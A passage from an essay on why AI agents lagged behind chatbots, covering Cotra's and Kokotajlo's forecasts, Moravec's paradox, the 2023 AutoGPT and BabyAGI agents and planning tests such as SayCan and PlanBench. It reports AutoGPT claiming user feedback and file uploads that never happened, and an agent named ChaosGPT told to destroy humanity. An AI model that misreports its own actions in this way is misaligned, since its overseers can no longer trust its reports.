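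On the other side, she listed several shortcuts. People can reward a step that they expect to pay off later, as parents do with tooth-brushing. Developers can train short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills may carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had already beaten people in matches of about 20 minutes after training with a horizon of about two minutes. But it won largely on fast tactics, and its long-term strategy was mediocre, so the example shows that a system can succeed at a long task without learning long-term strategy well.

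Cotra began her research inclined to think that skills with long feedback loops would account for most of the training computation, and ended it very uncertain. In one simple model, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. A share of 80% gave an overall horizon of 15 minutes, while 20% gave more than four years. In her final forecast, as Epoch AI summarises it, she gave 15% weight to short horizons, 30% to medium horizons, 20% to long horizons, 25% to other comparisons with biology, and 10% to the possibility that all of these greatly underestimate the computation required. The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2052.

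She thought models trained on quick feedback could be useful before then for work that comes in short, repetitive pieces, such as customer service, booking appointments, routine programming and finding citations. She also expected language models to contradict themselves over a long story more often than they made mistakes in grammar. Her early description of the gap also gives a reason for it: practice is easier to provide and more plentiful for short skills than for long ones.

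### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

A year later, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a forecast of the next five years in the form of a history. He described what seemed most likely to happen in 2022, assumed that it had happened, described 2023 on that basis, and so on. He relied on Cotra's forecast for the falling cost of computation, but sped it up by about half in the near term.

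| Year | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Fun but erratic, with few important uses | First attempts at assistants that run errands online; not very useful |
| 2023 | Wild excitement, and arguments over whether models have common sense | Assistants seem just around the corner, but most of the new apps don't work |
| 2024 | Growth slows and the excitement fades | Some apps start to work; models still lose the thread on most tasks |
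| 2025 | Researchers question models about their own safety and get confusing answers | A system plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts |
| 2026 | Companions that play video games with users and chat about them | Assistants finally do serious economic work |

Kokotajlo expected developers to build programs that combine many calls to a model, so that one call can direct or continue the work of another. He called these programs bureaucracies; developers later called them scaffolds. He predicted that the agents of 2024 would be weak because a single run of the model is like a snap judgment. A bureaucracy could have the model write notes to itself, but the model would get distracted and "wander into some silly direction". His remedy was to train the whole system by reinforcement learning, first on Diplomacy and then on other games.

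### The two forecasts against late 2026

Both forecasters expected fluent chatbots to arrive before models that could reliably do long tasks, and both explained why. They were right about the order, and the gap lasted years. They differed far more in their predictions of how long the gap would be.

Cotra's date now looks too late to many forecasters, but it has not been proved wrong, because no AI has yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 200%. Together with more spending and cheaper chips, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. An updated version of her model that uses the measured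 numbers gives a date of 2030.

The review also uses METR's measurements to rule out Cotra's short range, because models can already do tasks of that length and have not transformed the world. This confuses the two kinds of horizon. Her short-horizon hypothesis was that quick feedback would be enough if a model was trained with about 10^31 operations. GPT-3 was trained with about 10^23, and six years of growth at the review's rate brings the equivalent figure to about 10^29. Nobody has trained a model with enough computation to test the hypothesis.

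Progress on long tasks is better evidence about feedback. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that some of Cotra's shortcuts worked, at least in software, where a computer can often check the result quickly. She had thought it would take until 2030 or 2040 to learn how to exploit them fully.

Kokotajlo did better on dates. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the year he had given for chatbots that are fun to talk to. The autonomous agents of 2023 mostly failed, and METR's estimates of the time horizon of GPT-4o, released in 2024, were still under ten minutes. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with him and called its line about the arrival of AI assistants "very spot-on". Kokotajlo agreed, but said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

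He was assessing his own forecast, and he remembered it as a little more accurate than it was. He told Collier that he had predicted good agents that browse the internet for 2025. *What 2026 looks like* gives playing Diplomacy as the achievement of 2025 and predicts that assistants will become useful for serious work only in 2026. It also says that assistants "finally work" but gives no success rate, so the claim is hard to disprove.

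Other predictions in the story were wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that an AI beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, three years earlier than predicted, and that the expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had also been wrong about how agents would learn. Developers combined language models with reinforcement learning, as he had expected, but trained them on mathematics, programming and web research instead of games.

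## Moravec's paradox and the reversal of evolution's order

Cotra and Kokotajlo attributed the gap to how developers train models. Some AI researchers now explain it with an older idea from robotics. In the 1980s, roboticists noticed that computers did well at things adults find hard and badly at things any toddler can do, and they looked to evolution for the reason. The researchers who apply this idea to language models argue that knowledge comes more easily to machines than persistence because it evolved far more recently in animals.

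### Moravec, Brooks and the calendar of evolution

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now call this observation Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's evidence came from robotics laboratories. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers. As he recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991), programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a machine that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

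Moravec's explanation was that for hundreds of millions of years animals have had to see and move to survive, so large parts of the brain do these things extremely well. People don't notice the skill because everyone has it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it, so a computer doesn't have to be very good to match them.

Rodney Brooks led work on mobile robots at MIT and published *Elephants Don't Play Chess* in 1990. In those years he based an argument on the timeline of evolution. The table gives his dates and shows where each would fall if the history of life took one calendar year.

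| Arrival | Brooks's date | On a one-year calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion years ago | January 1 |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million years ago | November 4 |
| Mammals | 250 million years ago | December 5 |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million years ago | December 31, late afternoon |
| Writing | Less than 5,000 years ago | The last 45 seconds |
| Expert knowledge | The last few hundred years | The last few seconds |

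Biologists would adjust several of these dates, but not by enough to change the pattern. Brooks concluded that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple to add once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive. He thought those earlier abilities were the hard part because they took most of evolutionary history to develop.

The argument assumes that the time evolution spent on an ability measures its difficulty. But evolution does not set out to produce abilities one by one, and writing may have come late because it needed large settled societies, regardless of how hard it is for a brain. The timeline shows which abilities people built on top of others, but it is weaker evidence of what an engineer using a different method will find hard.

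### Starting with the last 45 seconds

Moravec expected robots to repeat evolution's order. In his 1991 forecast, the robots of 2000 to 2010 would have roughly the brainpower of a reptile. Robots in the 2010s would learn from reward and punishment like a small mammal, and robots in the 2020s would rehearse tasks in a simulated world and might be as smart as monkeys. Separately, conventional AI researchers would keep improving programs that reason. In the 2030s, engineers would combine these programs with the robots to make a machine with most human abilities.

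Developers of language models reversed this order. They trained the models first on writing, which occupies the last 45 seconds of Brooks's calendar, and only later to act for long stretches. This fits Moravec's claim that abstract thought is comparatively easy for machines, but it contradicts his view of everyday knowledge. He grouped common sense with perception and movement, at which he judged the computers of 1991 to be a million times less capable than people. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He expected robots to need this kind of knowledge in their simulators and thought it would take a large community of patient researchers to supply it, but GPT-4 learned to distinguish people from bicycles mostly from text.

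Some developers had tried to build agents first. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described one attempt in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). For OpenAI's Universe project, he worked on an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that begins by pressing keys at random hardly ever receives a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Karpathy now thinks the work came much too early and that developers needed a language model to build on.

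If Karpathy is right, the order was not an accident. Knowledge, or something models learn along with it, may have been a precondition for agency in machines. He suspects it was the ability to pick up and continue patterns in the text in front of the model, which pretraining also teaches. He thinks agents might do better with this ability and less stored knowledge, because they rely too much on what they remember from the internet.

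### Knowledge is easy, persistence is hard

Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) includes a restatement of the paradox. Patel remarked that all mammals keep learning throughout their lives and AI systems don't, while AI systems can solve difficult mathematics problems and almost no animal can. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, called this contrast "Moravec's paradox."

The hard ability in Patel's example is learning from what happens during a task, which an agent needs to avoid repeating its mistakes. This has little to do with perception or movement. More generally, the restated paradox is that knowledge is easy for machines and persistence is hard. Moravec's version gives no reason to expect trouble with a job such as organising a conference by email, which requires almost no perception or movement. On the restated version, the job should be hard because it takes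 three days and things go wrong.

Sutton blames language models' lack of goals. Like Legg and Hutter, he ties intelligence to achieving goals. He argues that predicting the next token is not a goal because it does not change the world. Without a goal, a system has no standard for ranking one action above another. He adds that a language model will not adjust when someone responds in a way it did not predict.

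Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem will sometimes write that its approach is wrong and start again. He added that a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics involves working out the consequences of known rules, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. Patel's first objection is still mostly valid, because abandoning a bad approach is error recovery, even if it happens within one problem.

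Sutton's argument, like janus's description of simulators, fits pretraining better than the reinforcement learning that now follows it. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he still credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

### Do animals inherit persistence?

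In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Karpathy disagreed with what Sutton said about animals in the interview. He pointed out that a baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It could not have learned this by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet, and Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution". He described the resulting models as ghosts, meaning imperfect imitations of people, distilled from documents.

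His essay *The space of minds* lists traits that evolution built into animals, including self-preservation, fear, curiosity, play, and drives for power and status. Failing at any important task could kill an animal, so evolution favoured general competence. A language model gets its basic behaviour from imitating text, and later training pushes it to collect rewards and please users. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws a similar contrast in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, between people, who care about the consequences of their actions, and language models, which have no desires of their own.

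These lists suggest an explanation of the gap, though Karpathy did not put it this way. An animal that gave up on food after one failed attempt would starve, so animals inherited a tendency to keep going, which people rely on when they plan a conference. Training on text instills much less of this tendency, because writers publish the finished report and leave out the afternoon they spent finding the error in the third draft.

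One objection is that DNA holds too little information. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compared the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA with the roughly 100 trillion connections in the brain. Even if every letter concerned the brain, each would have to specify more than 30,000 connections. Erdil concluded that the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts evolved, and that people learn the rest during their lives. Patel raised the same problem with Karpathy, who agreed that the information from evolution must be drastically compressed. This counts against the idea that people inherit detailed skills for long projects. It is a weaker objection to inherited drives, since a tendency to get hungry and keep searching may not take much information to specify.

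The example of a wasp in *Mind Children* is a more serious problem. The wasp leaves a paralysed caterpillar outside her burrow while she opens the entrance. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a short distance away, she fetches it and repeats the motions of opening the burrow, although it is already open. If the experimenter keeps moving it, she may continue until one of them is exhausted. Moravec compared her to a robot that knocks on a closed door forever, and proposed a small program that would detect repetition and make the robot "bored".

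The wasp has inherited persistence but not the ability to notice that something has changed, and long-horizon agency requires both. A drive to continue can therefore be only part of what language models lacked, and perhaps the less important part, since even a simple program can check a website every minute for ten years.

People also depend on culture for many long tasks. Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely. Henrich argues that nobody could reason out all the steps alone, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial-and-error learning. If Henrich is right, though, people learn some of their longest sequences of actions by imitation, which is also how language models learn.

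### What the paradox predicts

Erdil tried to use Moravec's idea to predict which tasks will be hard to automate, not just to explain failures afterwards. He proposed that a task will be hard to automate if it is old in evolutionary terms and doing it better has long helped animals survive and reproduce. Both conditions are necessary. Basic communication, for example, is old, but being good at it is of little use when everyone else is bad at it, so evolution did not improve it much. Erdil's other factor was data, because AI does better where it can train on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime.

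He also suggested a way to measure how much evolution has already improved a skill. People should be about equally good at a skill that evolution has improved heavily, as they are at turning food into energy, while the best people should be far ahead of the average at a skill it has not, as they are in mathematical research. Large differences between people with equal training therefore suggest that a skill will be automated early.

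In December 2024, Erdil used these ideas to predict that AI would take over research reasoning, software engineering and some forms of art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He also expected it to help with large parts of senior management. Software has gone the way he expected, but this was a fairly easy prediction because models were already much better at programming than at plumbing. Programming also has an enormous supply of examples online, so his second factor could explain the result without evolution.

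Erdil's forecast does not support the restated paradox. He did not treat persistence as a separate ability, and his test gives opposite answers depending on how persistence is described. It should be hard for machines if it means searching for food until one finds it, which is old and essential to survival, but easy if it means running a six-month project, which is new and which people do with widely varying skill. Anyone who uses evolution to predict progress on long tasks has to decide beforehand which description applies, because choosing after seeing the result makes the theory impossible to refute.

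The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that even the original paradox is true. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he notes that nobody has tested it by comparing how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI. He thinks the pattern appears because researchers focus on the tasks they find interesting. Playing noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, so neither attracts much discussion, which leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the same criticism, using single-digit arithmetic and geopolitical forecasting as examples.

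Narayanan also objects to the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in small worlds with complete rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed outside them. Reasoning about law or medicine requires common sense, which was supposed to be hard for computers. Computer vision was supposed to be hard too, until it improved dramatically around 2012. People then stopped citing it as an example of the paradox, which made the paradox look more reliable than it had been.

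The same criticism applies to the restated paradox. People remember GPT-4's bar exam score alongside its failures as an agent because the contrast is surprising. Nobody mentions that persistence is easy for the program that checks a website for ten years, and facts that nobody has written down are hard for a machine to know. The contrast in GPT-4 is still real, since OpenAI measured its exam performance and METR measured its performance as an agent. But Narayanan's point means that a few striking contrasts cannot establish a general rule about machines.

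### Software and robots in 2025 and 2026

METR's time-horizon estimates rose from minutes to about half a day in just under three years. If machines had struggled with long tasks because they lacked something that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, progress this fast would be very surprising.

Robots have not improved in the same way. In January 2026, Narayanan still listed playing soccer among the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and he wrote that people were waiting for robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers. Self-driving cars are an important exception, because they perceive and move through real streets. Narayanan considers them much safer than human drivers, but reaching that level took more than 15 years of testing on public roads.

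Fast progress on long software tasks and slower progress in physical work fit Moravec's original paradox better than the restated one. Moravec contrasted thinking with moving, and most of the difficulty is still in moving. A defender of the restated version could reply that models may have learned persistence only where tasks are tidy and feedback is quick. Narayanan similarly thinks reasoning works best where a computer can check the answer, and neither explanation depends on evolution.

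Karpathy's version is hard to test against these results because he allowed for almost any outcome. He wrote that further training might make ghosts more like animals, or that the two might stay permanently different, as planes and birds have. A better test would use long jobs that need no body and give little quick feedback, such as organising the conference. If agents learn these about as easily as they learned long programming tasks, the restated paradox will have described only a few years of AI development rather than machines in general.

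## 2023: AutoGPT and the forecasts of autonomous agents

Organising a conference, like most jobs people do at a computer, doesn't require a body. Sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer published AutoGPT, a free scaffold meant to let the model do such jobs on its own. AutoGPT and its imitators closely fit Kokotajlo's prediction for 2023 that most of the new apps would not work.

### Two programs in one month

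Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a small company in Edinburgh called Significant Gravitas, put AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on March 30, 2023. The project's description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, describes it as an experiment that strings together a model's "thoughts" to "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, created BabyAGI. According to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023), he saw people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for their startups and wondered whether GPT-4 could run a whole company. A friend suggested the name as a joke about artificial general intelligence. Kahn describes BabyAGI as a version of AutoGPT, but the documentation of *BabyAGI* dates Nakajima's first agent to March 28, two days before AutoGPT. The version he published had 105 lines of working code. It wrote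 lists of tasks and answers to them, but it could not act on the internet until other developers added that ability.

Both programs spread very quickly. GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and Xiao (2023) counted 44,000 stars for AutoGPT in seven days in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, written for the AI search software company Jina AI. *Agents on the Brain*, by the AI investor Sequoia Capital, reports more than 100,000 stars for AutoGPT on April 21 and 12,000 for BabyAGI. Starring a project takes one click, so these counts measure curiosity better than use.

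AutoGPT was also an early public test of the overhang idea. It gave thousands of people, for free, the loop, tools and memory that would have made GPT-4 a reliable agent if it had lacked nothing else. ARC had tried something similar before GPT-4's release, but with a small team and an unfinished version of the model.

### How the loop works

Chen, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, also published by Sequoia, read AutoGPT's code and found it fairly simple. One cycle goes as follows:

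1. *Goal.* The user names the agent, describes its role and gives it up to five goals.
2. *Prompt.* The program sends the model a text with the role, the goals, the available commands and as much of the recent history as will fit. The commands include searching the web, writing a file and running code.
3. *Proposed action.* The model replies in a fixed format, with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, some criticism of its own work and one command to run next.
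4. *Execution.* The program pauses for the user, who can approve the command, approve many steps in advance, type a comment or quit. It then runs the command.
5. *Stored result.* The program adds the result to the history and can save it in a database, where it can later look up earlier steps that seem relevant.
6. *Next prompt.* The program builds a new text from the goals, the updated history and anything it has looked up, and the cycle starts again.

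A user's notes, Thought Eddies' *Auto-GPT*, show a typical first cycle. The user created an agent called Finance-GPT to choose investments. The model started much as a human adviser might have. It generated a plan to search the web for the current state of the financial market and analyse the results, with a reminder not to rely too heavily on any one source.

### A search for campfire songs

New Atlas' *The insane promise* describes setting up an AutoGPT agent to find songs for a singalong. The agent chose five easy campfire songs and began collecting their lyrics and chords, but it replaced one song without mentioning the change. It put three songs in one file and the other two in separate files, which was untidy but close enough to what the writer wanted.

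The agent then started over. It spent ten or more steps searching music websites for more songs and added nothing to the list. The writer stopped it after 94 requests to OpenAI, which had cost about 45 cents. This was the writer's most successful attempt. An agent for designing birthday cards worked for ten minutes and returned the text it had been given with three short bullet points. Another, for finding news stories, got stuck in repeated searches almost immediately.

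For comparison, the writer gave the song task to ChatGPT with a web search extension. ChatGPT produced a list almost immediately, with links to song sheets, but none of the links worked. The agent had at least saved usable lyrics and chords, so the loop had some benefit.

The same writer had last programmed in the 1980s and needed help to install AutoGPT. The writer pasted each error message into ChatGPT and followed its advice, which solved the problems one after another. ChatGPT supplied the knowledge, while the writer noticed each error, asked about it and kept going. When AutoGPT had to notice and work through problems itself, it often could not get past a confusing website.

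### What a run cost

Xiao calculated the cost of a longer run from OpenAI's prices, which were $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of reply. He assumed that every step used all of the 8,000 tokens that GPT-4 could handle at once, with 80% of them in the prompt:

(6.4 × $0.03) + (1.6 × $0.06) = $0.288 per step

He thought a small task commonly took about 50 steps, which would cost $14.40. Someone who paid this to find a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again to find a Thanksgiving recipe, because AutoGPT could not save a sequence of steps that had worked and reuse it with one word changed.

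This estimate is high because many steps did not fill the limit. The song finder cost about half a cent per request, a sixtieth of Xiao's figure. At GPT-4's prices, half a cent covered only about 160 prompt tokens, and AutoGPT's instructions and list of commands were almost certainly longer. So most of those 94 requests probably went to cheaper models that AutoGPT could also use, such as GPT-3.5. Some of the failures that people blamed on GPT-4 may have come from a weaker model.

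### How the agents failed

Many users complained that the agents repeated themselves. Finance-GPT downloaded an article from Forbes and then kept trying to download it again. Chatterjee's *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* reports complaints that AutoGPT had spent a whole night in a loop without producing anything. *On AutoGPT* called this problem "easy enough to fix". A program can easily detect that an agent has run the same command five times, as Moravec proposed for his robot at the closed door. But detecting the loop was not enough in the Forbes case, because the user had already noticed it and told the agent to look for mutual funds instead, and the agent still kept trying to download the article.

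The agents also invented results. A tester at Tom's Hardware asked AutoGPT for a Windows tutorial. After the first draft, the agent proposed trying it out on a sample group of users, and the tester agreed. About ten seconds later, it reported that it had improved the tutorial "based on the feedback received", though it had no way of contacting anyone. In another run, it mentioned having successfully uploaded files to a web server, which it also could not do. Such an invention matters more in an agent's loop than in a chat, because it goes into the history and the model plans the next step as if it had happened.

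Other failures came from losing track of earlier decisions or instructions. The same tester asked BabyAGI for five Windows tutorials. It listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, but then kept replacing the list and starting again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps before. AutoGPT had instructions to write a privacy policy for an invented company that collects no user data, but its policy said that the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. The instruction was still in the main agent's context, because AutoGPT repeats the goals in each prompt. But the agent had planned to delegate the web pages to a copy of the model, which may never have received the instruction.

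Finally, the agents could not tell when they had finished. The song finder kept searching after it had done its job. Tom's Hardware's tester made stopping one of AutoGPT's goals as a precaution, and BabyAGI ran until the tester shut it down. A second attempt with Finance-GPT had the opposite problem. The agent wrote a five-point plan and then chose a command called "do_nothing". When the user asked for some shares worth buying, it wrote the same plan and chose "do_nothing" again.

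Chen describes an agent that failed to recover from an error. It tried to open a Twitter post, received the message "403: Unauthorized", and got stuck because it did not consider that logging in might change the response. GPT-4 could explain what a 403 error means when asked. Chen wrote that agents were "very good at describing plausible solutions but very poor at executing on them". Sequoia stood to gain from enthusiasm about agents, which makes this criticism more credible.

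These reports come from a few people who each tried a few tasks, usually without recording which model handled which step. The success stories were equally weak evidence. One user boasted that AutoGPT had built a website in under three minutes, but New Atlas noted that such sites were often just a contact form on a coloured background. Joshua Browder, who runs the consumer service DoNotPay, said that AutoGPT had saved him $217.85, but New Atlas suspected that his own company's software had done most of the work. Controlled tests that gave every model the same tasks later confirmed that models were much better at describing a plan than at carrying it out.

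The failures made the agents less dangerous as well as less useful. Someone set up an AutoGPT agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets about people. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, told Kahn that he thought the most immediate risk was an unexpectedly large bill from OpenAI, though it was easy to imagine agents that would be difficult to control.

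### Forecasts from 2023 to 2025

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and was then running the AI assistant startup Inflection AI, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He told Bloomberg that the old test doesn't measure whether a system can plan over long periods, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). In his version, an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by finding a business opportunity, designing a product, finding a manufacturer and selling the product online.

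Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) objects that many intelligent, capable people would do badly at this test or refuse to take it. One reader added that luck has a lot to do with whether a product sells. Another reader, Kenny Easwaran, defended the test, arguing that a system able to make this profit reliably would soon have a great deal of wealth and power, whether or not it counted as intelligent. This makes the test more relevant to AI risk than to measuring skill at long tasks, since an agent could complete every step competently and still fail because nobody wanted the product.

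Gates made a broader forecast that November in *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*. He wrote that software was "still pretty dumb" because people needed a different app for each task. He expected that they would soon tell a device what they wanted done in ordinary language. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that anyone online would be able to have an AI assistant "far beyond today's technology".

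Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that agents "may" join the workforce that year. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year* (2025) quotes his sentence but opens by reporting that they "will". VentureBeat (2025) made the same change in a heading.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. In the scenario, the personal assistants of mid-2025 are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, while programming agents already do more valuable work. That October, Karpathy said in his interview with Patel that the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that agents would take about a decade.

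| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user of the forum Hacker News, spring 2023 | AutoGPT "will be amazing in a year or so" | Spring 2024 | Early by a year or two, if it means agents in general |
| Suleyman, June 2023 | AI will pass the $1 million test "sometime in the next two years" (Bloomberg's wording) | June 2025 | Missed; no AI is publicly known to have passed |
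| Gates, November 2023 | "In the next five years, this will change completely" | November 2028 | Still open |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Defensible for programming, too early for most other work |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Assistants impressive in examples but unreliable (paraphrase) | Mid-2025 | About right |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | "the Decade of the Agent" | About 2035 | Still open |

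### Which forecasts were early and which were wrong

A forecast is early if what it predicts happens a year or two late, and wrong if that does not happen or if the forecaster misjudged what was needed. The Hacker News user whom Chatterjee quotes complaining about a wasted $10 was early. The time horizons METR measured were still minutes long in 2024 and reached about half a day in early 2026, mostly on software tasks.

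People who expected quick fixes to the scaffold to make AutoGPT useful were wrong about why it fell short. *On AutoGPT* points to "obvious low-hanging-fruit improvements". Chen also listed many such improvements, including a better web browser and a way to rank possible actions, but added that agents would need better models too. METR later compared two scaffolds and found only small differences, which supports Chen.

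Altman's forecast is harder to judge because it had two parts. The first, that some agents might join the workforce, is easy to meet. The second was that they might "materially change the output of companies". The technology writer Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, concluded in January 2026 that none of this had happened. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had promised help with paperwork and hotel bookings. As a counterexample, Newport cited OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website.

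Newport accepted that agents had become very good at programming, citing Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He placed that progress in earlier years, but both companies released these agents in 2025, so they support Altman's forecast. OpenAI's estimates of how many research tasks its agents complete also suggest that the forecast was about a year early for work like the company's, though an outside measurement would be better evidence.

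Suleyman's forecast missed its deadline by a wider margin. Starting a business and selling a product takes a person weeks or months, and eight months after his deadline agents' time horizons were still far shorter than that. He may turn out to have been early rather than wrong if an AI passes his test in the next few years. In 2023 a Language Log reader predicted that the kind of intelligence Suleyman wanted would always be two years away, and that prediction has not yet been disproved.

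Some of the sceptics have done worse. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, told Newport that the technology behind the agents of 2025 would never deliver what companies had promised. He called the agents "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". He was proved wrong about programming within a few months at most. He may still be right about booking trips and filling in forms, which METR's tasks hardly test. Newport presents Karpathy as implicitly agreeing with Marcus, but they disagree about the main point. Karpathy thinks language-model agents will need about ten years of work, while Marcus thinks more work on them will not be enough.

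A larger claim appeared in September 2026, when *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* (Puri, 2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, in 88 hours. Mathematicians had not yet verified the solution. The length of the run proves little by itself, since AutoGPT could also run all night. But if the solution is correct, it will be very hard to argue that agents built on language models cannot finish long and difficult work, at least in mathematics.

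## 2022 to 2025: tests that separated describing a plan from carrying it out

The complaints about AutoGPT were anecdotal, but researchers also ran controlled tests. Several tests from these years scored what a model said should be done separately from what it then did. Some of the failures were due to vocabulary or a clumsy robot. In others, the model could state a rule correctly but still broke it.

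### Household chores

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues asked GPT-3 and other models to write plans for 88 household tasks, such as getting a glass of milk. Each prompt included one example task with its plan. Ten people judged whether the steps would complete the task. They accepted 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model and 70% of the human-written plans, a difference within the margin of error. But VirtualHome, a simulated house, could run only 8% of GPT-3's plans, compared with all of the human-written ones.

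The comparison between human and GPT-3 plans was uneven. People wrote their plans in a graphical program that offered only steps the simulator accepts, so their plans always ran but sometimes left out things the simulator could not express. GPT-3 had no list of the 42 permitted actions, so it might write "microwave the chocolate milk", which makes sense to a person but matches no action in VirtualHome. Other GPT-3 plans failed because they skipped a necessary step, such as opening the fridge before taking the milk.

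To separate these problems, Huang and colleagues used a second language model to replace each step with the closest of 47,522 permitted ones. GPT-3 saw each replacement before writing its next step. The simulator could then run 73% of the plans, though the judges accepted only 66%. Much of the original gap therefore came from translating GPT-3's steps into permitted ones, which a better scaffold could mostly fix. GPT-3 wrote its plans without seeing the house, so the study measured whether a plan could run and tells us little about how a model reacts when one goes wrong.

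A few months later, Google put a language model in charge of a real robot. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described SayCan, a system that picks each step by multiplying two probabilities:

score of a skill = P(the skill is useful for the instruction) × P(the robot can do it now)

SayCan chooses a robot's next step by giving each of the robot's skills two scores. A language model, PaLM, scores how useful the skill would be for the request, and a program trained on the robot's experience scores how likely the skill is to succeed. If someone has spilled a drink, PaLM alone might suggest a vacuum cleaner. The robot has no skill for using one, so SayCan chooses "find a sponge", adds that step to the prompt and scores all the skills again.

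For each of 101 instructions, three people judged the plan and, separately, a video of what the robot did. No person did the tasks for comparison.

| Test | Correct plans | Successful executions |
|---|---|---|
| Practice kitchen, 101 instructions | 84% | 74% |
| Real office kitchen, the same 101 | 81% | 60% |
| Long instructions only, real kitchen | 73% | 47% |
| Tasks with a drawer, 21 instructions | 100% | 33% |

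The gap between planning and execution is widest in the drawer tasks, but it reveals almost nothing about language models. PaLM chose the right steps every time, and the failures came from the robot's arm, as Moravec would have expected. PaLM's planning failures are more relevant. On long instructions, it most often went wrong by stopping early, for example after fetching one of two objects. That is a failure to keep track of a goal, which a better arm would not fix.

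Both sets of scores describe the models of 2022, and neither study set up a leaderboard for later ones.

### One puzzle under two sets of names

A plan can also read well but be wrong. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested for this with puzzles whose answers a program can check. In the best-known puzzle, a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

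In one puzzle, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to put orange on red. Yellow is in the way, so the shortest solution is to take yellow off, put it on the table, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4 took six steps instead of four because it also lifted red off blue unnecessarily. Its solution counted as correct, though it would have failed a separate test that requires the shortest plan.

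*PlanBench* also contains the same puzzles with the names changed. "On top of" becomes "craves", a free hand becomes "harmony", and other verbs replace the names of the four actions. The rules still specify what each action requires and changes, so the two versions are equivalent for a conventional planning program.

| With blocks | With the names changed |
|---|---|
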